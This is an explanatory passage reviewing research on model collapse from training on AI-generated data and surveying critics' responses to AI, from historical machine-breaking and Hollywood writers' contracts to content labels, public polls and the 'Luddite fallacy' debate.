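Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known with experiments first released in 2023 and published in *Nature* in July 2024. They took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. The model then read each passage of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and wrote the next 64, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next generation on that dataset and continued this way for nine generations. They repeated the whole experiment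 five times.

The researchers tested each generation on real articles using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The original model scored 115 before the extra training and 34 after it. Generations trained only on AI text scored 20 to 28 points worse than that. When each generation was also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

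Given a passage about who designed medieval church towers, the first model continued writing about churches, while the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later generations wrote more of what the original model was likely to write, but also some things it would almost never have written.

The experiment shows that collapse can happen in a real language model, but its conditions were harsh. In the main version, the researchers kept no human text for training the later generations. They also generated text by searching for likely continuations rather than sampling at random, which probably removed some rare wording by itself. Even so, the later models predicted the articles much better than OPT-125m had before its extra training.

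### Keeping the original data

The Habsburgs could not have children with their ancestors of two centuries earlier, but an AI company can train a new model on the same old books. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested whether this makes a difference. They trained small language models on a collection of simple children's stories, had each model write an equally large new collection, and either replaced the old stories with the new ones or added the new ones to the pile. (The "original" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment says little about losing the variety of human writing.)

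When researchers replaced the original stories with AI-generated ones, each generation of models predicted the originals less well, but performance stayed the same or improved when they added the generated stories to the originals. The larger amount of training data does not fully explain the difference, because models trained on an equally large set of only newly generated stories still got worse, though more slowly.

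Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If the first model's error is 1, the expected errors of later ones are:

| Model | Old data replaced | Old data kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 |
| 10th | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100th | 100 | 1.63 |

If each round's data replaces the old data, every round adds its full noise. If the old data is kept, the data from round *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the total, so its noise shifts the result by 1/*i* as much and adds 1/*i*² as much to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the squared error stays bounded.

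This prevents runaway error, but a model can still end up 64% worse than the first one. In an experiment with pictures of faces, keeping the old data slowed the decline without stopping it. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. In *Nepotistically Trained Generative Image Models Collapse*, Bohacek and Farid (2025) found that retraining image generators on even small amounts of their own output badly distorted their pictures, and that further training on real images did not fully repair the damage.

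New human text also helps, even if nobody can tell it apart from the AI text. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied bell curves fitted to a growing dataset in which each new batch mixes real and generated data. They proved that the estimates eventually converge on the true values if any fixed share of each batch is real, however small. If less than half of each batch is AI-generated, the estimate of the curve's centre improves about as fast as possible. Above half, learning slows, and it becomes extremely slow as the AI share approaches 100%.

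Sadowski told the private bank LGT, "We don't know the tipping point yet." For bell curves, there may be no tipping point below 100%, only a growing delay. Language is far more complicated than a bell curve, so the 50% mark is not a safety limit for the web.

### Checking and filtering

AI companies also deliberately train models on AI-generated text, which would make little sense if all of it were harmful. This text can be useful because the companies can select what to keep. If a model attempts a thousand mathematics problems and a program discards the wrong answers, the remaining data shows which attempts worked, which the raw output did not. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which checked AI data was much better for training than unchecked data, and in some settings better than the full human-written dataset.

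This helps less with prose, which is much harder to check than a proof. Checking can also reduce variety if only the usual way of solving a problem passes.

Companies can try to screen AI writing out of ordinary web text before training. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, 2026) proposes testing a whole collection of text for signs of AI writing, such as a narrow vocabulary and missing rare phrases. Tests of the method so far are small and cover only English. The method could also reject human writing that is simple or repetitive, such as children's stories or safety instructions.

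### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Researchers disagree about whether collapse is a threat partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Under the strictest, any loss compared with training on real data counts as collapse. Under another, the error has to grow without limit. Others concern the disappearance of rare cases, the loss of all variety or the appearance of things that were never in the original data.

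Two teams drew opposite conclusions from the same graph, which showed that a face generator's error had doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the model had got worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought it showed that collapse had been avoided, because the error had stopped growing.

Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic fall in average performance, because companies keep old data, add new data and get better at filtering. They expect models to lose some rare material, but don't know how much. Some of them also worked on the study by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent support for the optimistic view.

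### How the prediction has fared

The prediction of a general, visible decline has been wrong so far. Models kept improving through 2026 while AI text on the web grew, and they now solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. The original warning was about models trained on a web full of AI text, and companies have been training such models for several years, though a critic can still say that the decline will come later.

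Unchecked AI text in the training data may have made models worse than they would otherwise have been, even though the models improved overall. Companies also used more computing power, better training methods and AI data they had checked, and the gains from these could outweigh the loss.

Average scores can also hide the loss of rare knowledge. Suppose, with invented figures, that 99% of a test's questions are about common subjects and 1% are about rare ones, such as a local custom or an unusual disease. If a new model raises the score on the common questions from 80% to 90% but lowers it on the rare ones from 60% to 30%, the overall score still rises from 79.8% to 89.4%. People who ask about the rare subjects would get worse answers despite the higher overall score.

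Small languages may be at particular risk. If people have put only ten million words of a language online, somebody with a translation program could quickly and cheaply add another ten million, so AI text could make up most of what is available in that language even if it remains a minority of the whole web. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports the argument that such languages, and marginalised communities, may experience collapse earlier and more severely. This is plausible, but the argument is based on how collapse works, not on measurements of current models. A better model may write a small language more accurately than its predecessor, even after learning from some bad translations.

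AI-written web pages resemble one another more than other pages do, but this does not prove that models are collapsing. Companies train chatbots to give answers that people prefer, which reduces variety even if the original training data contained no AI text.

### What would settle it

Researchers could look for losses by giving successive models the same test of rare knowledge, including languages with few speakers, dialects and little-known facts, and reporting those scores separately from the average. They would have to turn off web search, since search results can hide gaps in the model itself.

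They would also need to measure accuracy and coverage separately. A model that writes only about ten common birds may get every fact right but no longer cover hundreds of other species. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, a 2026 paper, estimates how likely a model's coverage of a rare group is to fall below a set fraction of its original level. To measure coverage in fiction, researchers could ask a model for the same kind of story many times, count the distinct plots and compare that number with the number a group of people produces.

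Finding a loss would not show that AI-generated text caused it. To test that, researchers would have to train two models of the same size with the same methods and amount of text. They would train one on the web as it is and the other on text known to be written by people, and test both before any training on people's preferences. The human text would have to be as recent and cover the same subjects, or the comparison would partly measure differences in date and subject. Old archives are easy to obtain but out of date, and detectors used to filter recent text miss AI text that somebody has reworded. Researchers could pay people to write new text, but collecting enough would be expensive, especially in languages with few speakers.

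## What the critics want done, and the case against it

Models have kept improving, so critics can't count on AI to fail on its own. They have to bargain over it, refuse it or persuade governments and platforms to limit it. Their oldest precedent for bargaining over a technology is machine-breaking.

### Bargaining by riot

In *The machine breakers*, Hobsbawm (1952) called much of the wrecking of the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries "collective bargaining by riot". Hobsbawm, a Marxist historian, wanted to rebut the view that early workers had lashed out blindly. Many of them had nothing against the machines they broke and wanted better terms from the owners.

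A strike works only if nearly everybody stops. Textile workers lived in scattered villages, had no strike funds and could seldom prevent a hungry neighbour from taking their work. Breaking the knitting frames solved this problem because nobody could work on a broken one, and the employer lost his equipment as well as a few weeks' profit. In 1814 the town clerk of Nottingham observed that knitters could strike against one local firm because most of its workers owned their frames. Other firms controlled their knitters by renting frames to them, so he thought destroying the frames was perhaps the best way to put pressure on those firms.

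The tactic sometimes worked. Weavers in the west of England rioted in 1726 and 1727, and Parliament then approved an agreement that gave them most of what they wanted. Northumberland miners burned pit-head machinery in the 1740s and won a sizeable pay rise. The threat alone could be enough. In 1829 a colliery manager told a House of Lords committee that he did not think owners in the north-east could cut wages without risking the destruction of their mines.

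Breaking machines to keep them out was less successful. Hobsbawm thought it could not have stopped industrial capitalism, but it did cause some delays. After their attacks in 1802, Wiltshire shearmen kept out finishing machines for some years. Farm labourers smashed threshing machines across southern England in 1830, and the machines never returned on the old scale, though the labourers soon lost the wage rises they had won. Some farmers had put their own machines out to be smashed, and Hobsbawm admitted he could not separate the workers' influence from that of employers who also disliked the machines. He also chose his cases to show that riots could succeed, so we can't tell from them how often riots failed.

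None of this transfers easily to AI. A hosier's frames stood in a few villages, whereas an AI company can run copies of a model in many data centres. Wrecking a data centre would also harm hospitals and other bystanders. The nearest lawful equivalent is a strike, which works only while the employer still needs the strikers. Later unions mostly stopped trying to keep machines out and instead sought union pay and conditions for the people who ran them, which is also what today's critics usually want.

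### The writers' agreements

Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023. Under the contract they won, AI-generated text does not count as a writer's work or as source material. Studios pay less for a rewrite than for an original script, so without the rule, a studio could generate a draft and hire a writer to fix it at the lower rate, much as translation agencies did with post-editing. Studios must also tell writers if any material given to them is AI-generated.

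The successor agreement runs from May 2026 to May 2030 and keeps these protections, according to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* (2026). Under its main new AI rule, a company that licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system must notify the union in writing, and the union can ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers. Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026) notes that the studios did not agree to pay, which was a key union demand. Members still approved the deal by 4,282 votes to 456, according to Writers Guild of America East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026).

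In 2026 the union's negotiators concentrated instead on rescuing the members' health fund, because the industry had shrunk and health costs had soared. The companies agreed to put in $280 million more over the contract, and the members accepted higher premiums. A contract can set the price of a writer's work, but it can't make a studio commission any. It also doesn't bind companies that never signed it, or people who make videos with AI and post them online.

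These agreements are the best example of critics getting terms close to those the stockingers wanted. Their effect is hard to measure because no similar group of Hollywood writers worked without them.

### Refusing to use AI

Some critics stop using AI themselves. In May 2026 the programmer Chad Whitacre announced in a typewritten letter that he was leaving technology to live offline. Willison (2026), a programmer who collects examples of the backlash, quotes Whitacre's plan to become "AI Amish", with cars and electric light but no internet. Whitacre had earlier spent more than twelve hours on each of three days building software with Claude, and wrote that he had felt intoxicated, then disturbed.

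Professional refusal aims to change what a whole institution does. In June 2025, academics in the Netherlands published an open letter against the "uncritical adoption" of AI in universities. They asked universities to keep AI out of their software, ban it from student assignments and stop repeating the industry's hype. In *The Roots of this Tree are Rotten!*, a pamphlet for university staff, Mitchell and Quiñonez (2026) go further, arguing that no use of generative AI can be ethical. They object to training on "stolen content", environmental damage, bias and harm to critical thinking, and ask why universities are signing expensive contracts with AI companies while cutting budgets.

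The critics' argument about critical thinking is weak because the studies they cite include those by Kosmyna and Gerlich, which did not test for lasting decline. Their question about budgets doesn't depend on those studies. A university that pays for chatbots should be able to say what it expects students to gain.

Refusing to use AI is easier when everyone does it. A student who writes her own essays may get lower marks than classmates who use AI, but she is at no disadvantage if the whole class is banned from using it and the teacher can enforce the ban. The open letters have not stopped universities from adopting AI. California State University, for example, has advertised itself as the country's first and largest "AI-empowered" university system.

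Roughly half of American adults never use chatbots, but few of them seem to be abstaining in protest. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Why don't people use chatbots?*, asked these non-users about five reasons. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, worry about personal data for 54%, distrust of the answers for 45% and not knowing how for 29%. Two-thirds thought they were unlikely to start within a year. The researchers did not ask about jobs, lost skills or training data, so the survey can't show how many people refuse for the critics' reasons.

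AI is hard to avoid even for people who don't use chatbots. In the same survey, 49% of adults used chatbots, but 60% read the AI summaries at the top of search results. So at least 11% of adults, more than a fifth of those who didn't use chatbots, read the summaries.

### Labels and limits on AI content

Labels are meant to stop cheap goods from passing for careful ones, the problem that the stockingers had with cut-ups. China has required services to label AI-generated content since September 2025, with visible marks and hidden ones in the file. The European Union's AI Act set a deadline of August 2026 for AI companies to make their systems' output detectable by machines and for publishers to start disclosing deepfakes. The European Commission later proposed giving existing systems more time to add the marks. The Act also requires publishers to disclose AI-written text on matters of public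 interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility, so such text can go unlabelled even if AI wrote all of it.

Labels depend on publishers' honesty, but readers give labelled work lower ratings, which discourages publishers from being honest. Americans leaned negative about AI's involvement in all seven cases that Pew Research Center described to them, though many had no opinion (Kennedy, 2025, *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*). Partial labelling can also mislead. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings. People may similarly assume that a page without an AI label was written by a human.

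Platforms can also make slop less profitable. In January 2026 the music shop Bandcamp banned music made wholly or largely with AI. Pinterest and TikTok let users ask to see less AI-generated material, and Deezer leaves AI tracks out of its recommendations. Limits like these can work even if listeners can't recognise AI songs, as long as the platform can. But a ban excludes musicians who use AI with great care as well as fraudsters.

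### Practising without the answers

Remedies for lost skill try to keep people doing some of the work. Schools can set supervised exams, and hospitals can schedule sessions with the software off, though none of the colonoscopy studies tested whether such sessions preserve doctors' skills. The evidence is better for AI tutors that withhold answers. One such design prevented harm to students' learning in Turkey, and instructor-designed tools raised exam scores across 19 universities.

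In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google introduced study modes, in which the chatbot asks questions and gives hints. A student can leave the mode whenever she wants the answer. In the trials, students could not turn the design off, though they could presumably open another chatbot at home. A study mode may therefore be much more helpful to students who already want to learn than to those who want to finish the work.

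### What the public fears

More Americans are negative than positive about AI in all five surveys that Roser compares in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026). The table below shows that the size of the gap depends on the question. It draws on his comparison and three other reports: *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026), *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) and *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, Elon University, 2026).

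| What the pollsters asked in 2026 | Negative | Positive | Equal or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? (Pew, June; Roser) | 52% | 9% | 37% |
| Will AI's impact on society over the next 20 years be positive or negative? (Pew, February; Gottfried and colleagues) | 40% | 16% | 31% |
| Will its impact on you personally be positive or negative? (same survey) | 31% | 23% | 27% |
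| Will AI do more harm or more good in your day-to-day life? (Quinnipiac University Poll, September) | 53% | 34% | Not an option |
| Will AI undermine our sense of purpose by replacing people in most tasks, or help us find more by freeing us from routine ones? (Rainie and Anderson, May) | 64% | 36% | Not an option |

Only 9% chose the positive answer in Pew's June survey, but more than a third chose the middle option, saying they were equally concerned and excited. Without that option, some of them would presumably have chosen "more good".

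Many people share the critics' worries about work and thinking. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 81% of the youngest adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. Rainie and Anderson found that 55% of respondents were not confident that people would keep their ability to think critically, while 15% were confident. But public fear extends well beyond neo-Luddite concerns. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, though people can worry about something they think unlikely.

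Most people don't want AI abolished. In the September poll, 30% said American AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten want the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

Many of those who object use AI anyway. Gottfried and colleagues report that among Americans under 30, 66% use chatbots and 48% expect AI to harm society, more than in any older group. These shares add up to 114%, so at least 14% of young adults must do both, and probably many more do. In a Gallup survey of people aged 14 to 29, about half used AI every week. The share who said it made them angry rose from 22% to 31% in a year, according to K-12 Dive.

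A student can use a chatbot because her classmates do and still wish that none of them had it, though defenders may see this as hypocrisy. Users are also divided about their own habits. Rainie and Anderson found that 39% of users felt they were growing too dependent on AI for answers and 51% felt lazy at least some of the time. Yet 42% said that AI had improved their critical thinking, and only 8% said that it had worsened it. People seem to fear for other people's minds more than for their own. They could be wrong about either, since students misjudged AI's effect on their own learning in both directions.

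### The "Luddite fallacy"

Economists use the term "Luddite fallacy" for the belief that labour-saving machines must leave fewer jobs overall. The mistake is to assume a fixed amount of work. Suppose software halves the time a translation takes, and the price falls by half. If clients order twice as many translations, translators work the same total hours. If clients order three times as many, total hours rise by half. If clients order no more than before, they can spend the savings on something else, which other people have to make.

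New kinds of work also appear. David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Cash machines are another common example. The economist James Bessen found that the average urban bank branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, but banks opened 43% more urban branches, which made up for nearly all the loss. The number of tellers fell sharply later, once customers could bank on their phones.

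This is a good answer to anyone who predicts permanent mass unemployment just because AI can do existing jobs. American employment figures don't show a collapse either, despite the fall among young workers in jobs exposed to AI. But the argument is about the number of jobs, so it doesn't address most of the critics' claims. A country can have full employment in jobs that need less skill, pay less or depend on a single supplier.

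The argument also relies on people being better than machines at some of the new work. The looms that replaced weavers could not also drive trains or keep accounts, but a general AI system may be able to take on a new task as soon as somebody invents it. Demand would then create more work for AI, and people would have jobs only where they are still better or cheaper, or where customers want a human.

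### Panics that keep coming back

The psychologist Amy Orben offers defenders a different argument in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). She begins with a 1941 study that reported that more than half of the children examined were addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Adults later had similar fears about television, video games and social media.

Orben describes a cycle in which a new technology becomes popular, often among the young, and parents and politicians become alarmed. Politicians ask scientists for answers, but the scientists start almost from nothing because they treat each technology as unique and have no general theory to build on. Good evidence takes years, so politicians act without it or lose interest. By the time researchers have better methods, the public is worrying about a newer technology.

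Research on AI and thinking has followed part of this pattern: the first studies drew great attention before anyone had tested for lasting decline. Orben's account is a good reason to distrust the first alarming results, but it doesn't show that the alarm is false. Much of her criticism is of how slowly researchers produce useful answers.

### What people lose by refusing

Refusing AI can also do harm. A doctor who avoids polyp-detection software to protect her skills, for example, may miss growths that the software would have marked.

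Defenders emphasize the benefits to people who never had an expert to ask. Less skilled people gained the most in several studies, including those of support agents and story writers. In Nigeria, a World Bank team gave randomly chosen secondary students six weeks of after-school English lessons with a chatbot and a teacher to guide them. These students scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on a final test than students who had no extra lessons, so some of the gain probably came from the additional time and teaching. Outside school, 49% of AI users told Rainie and Anderson that a chatbot had played a role in managing a medical condition, but they did not say whether it had helped.

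These benefits don't automatically go to the people with the least. Gottfried and colleagues found that 66% of Americans with higher incomes use chatbots, compared with 41% of those with lower incomes. A tenant with no lawyer could gain much more from AI than a client who uses it to prepare for a meeting with their lawyer, but the tenant is less likely to be using it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes part of the critics' case. In an August 2026 statement that Willison reproduces, he blames public hostility on a general distrust of companies and governments. He also says the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that they have not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world.

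### The critics' replies

Critics answer the "Luddite fallacy" argument by pointing to the people who lost. Later generations were richer, but that did nothing for the handloom weavers whose wages had collapsed. Historians can establish how much those workers lost and for how long, and economists can track what translators or programmers displaced today earn five years later. But whether the gains justify the losses is a question of values. Suppose a change brings customers $10 million and costs a hundred workers $50,000 each. The customers could compensate the workers in full and still be $5 million better off. If nobody compensates the workers, the figures don't settle whether the change was fair. The "Old Weaver" of 1812 thought such changes were fair, while a neo-Luddite thinks the workers had a right to be asked.

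Critics reply to Orben's history that people remember only the mistaken alarms as panics. Early warnings about asbestos, leaded petrol and cigarettes were also unwelcome to industry, and they were right. A fair test would list the warnings, right and wrong, that people gave about new technologies at the time and count how many came true. Even if few did, a warning about AI could be worth acting on if the harm would be severe and hard to undo. How much evidence to require before acting, and whether the company or the critic should provide it, depends on how people weigh delayed benefits against lost skills.

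Critics also argue that AI affects far more kinds of mental work than earlier tools did. They are right, and this makes the studies of calculators less reassuring. A displaced bookkeeper could once retrain for other office work, but AI may be changing that work too. Researchers can test this by checking whether people who leave exposed jobs find others at similar pay, and whether new occupations employ people or rely mostly on AI. But because AI can help with more kinds of work, people who refuse to use it also give up more.

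Some disagreements would remain even if researchers answered all these questions, because no experiment could settle them. A translator might accept that AI translates as well as she does and costs her clients less, and that she could find another job at the same salary. She might still want to keep translating because she is good at it and likes the work. Defenders of AI can reply that her clients don't owe her the work.
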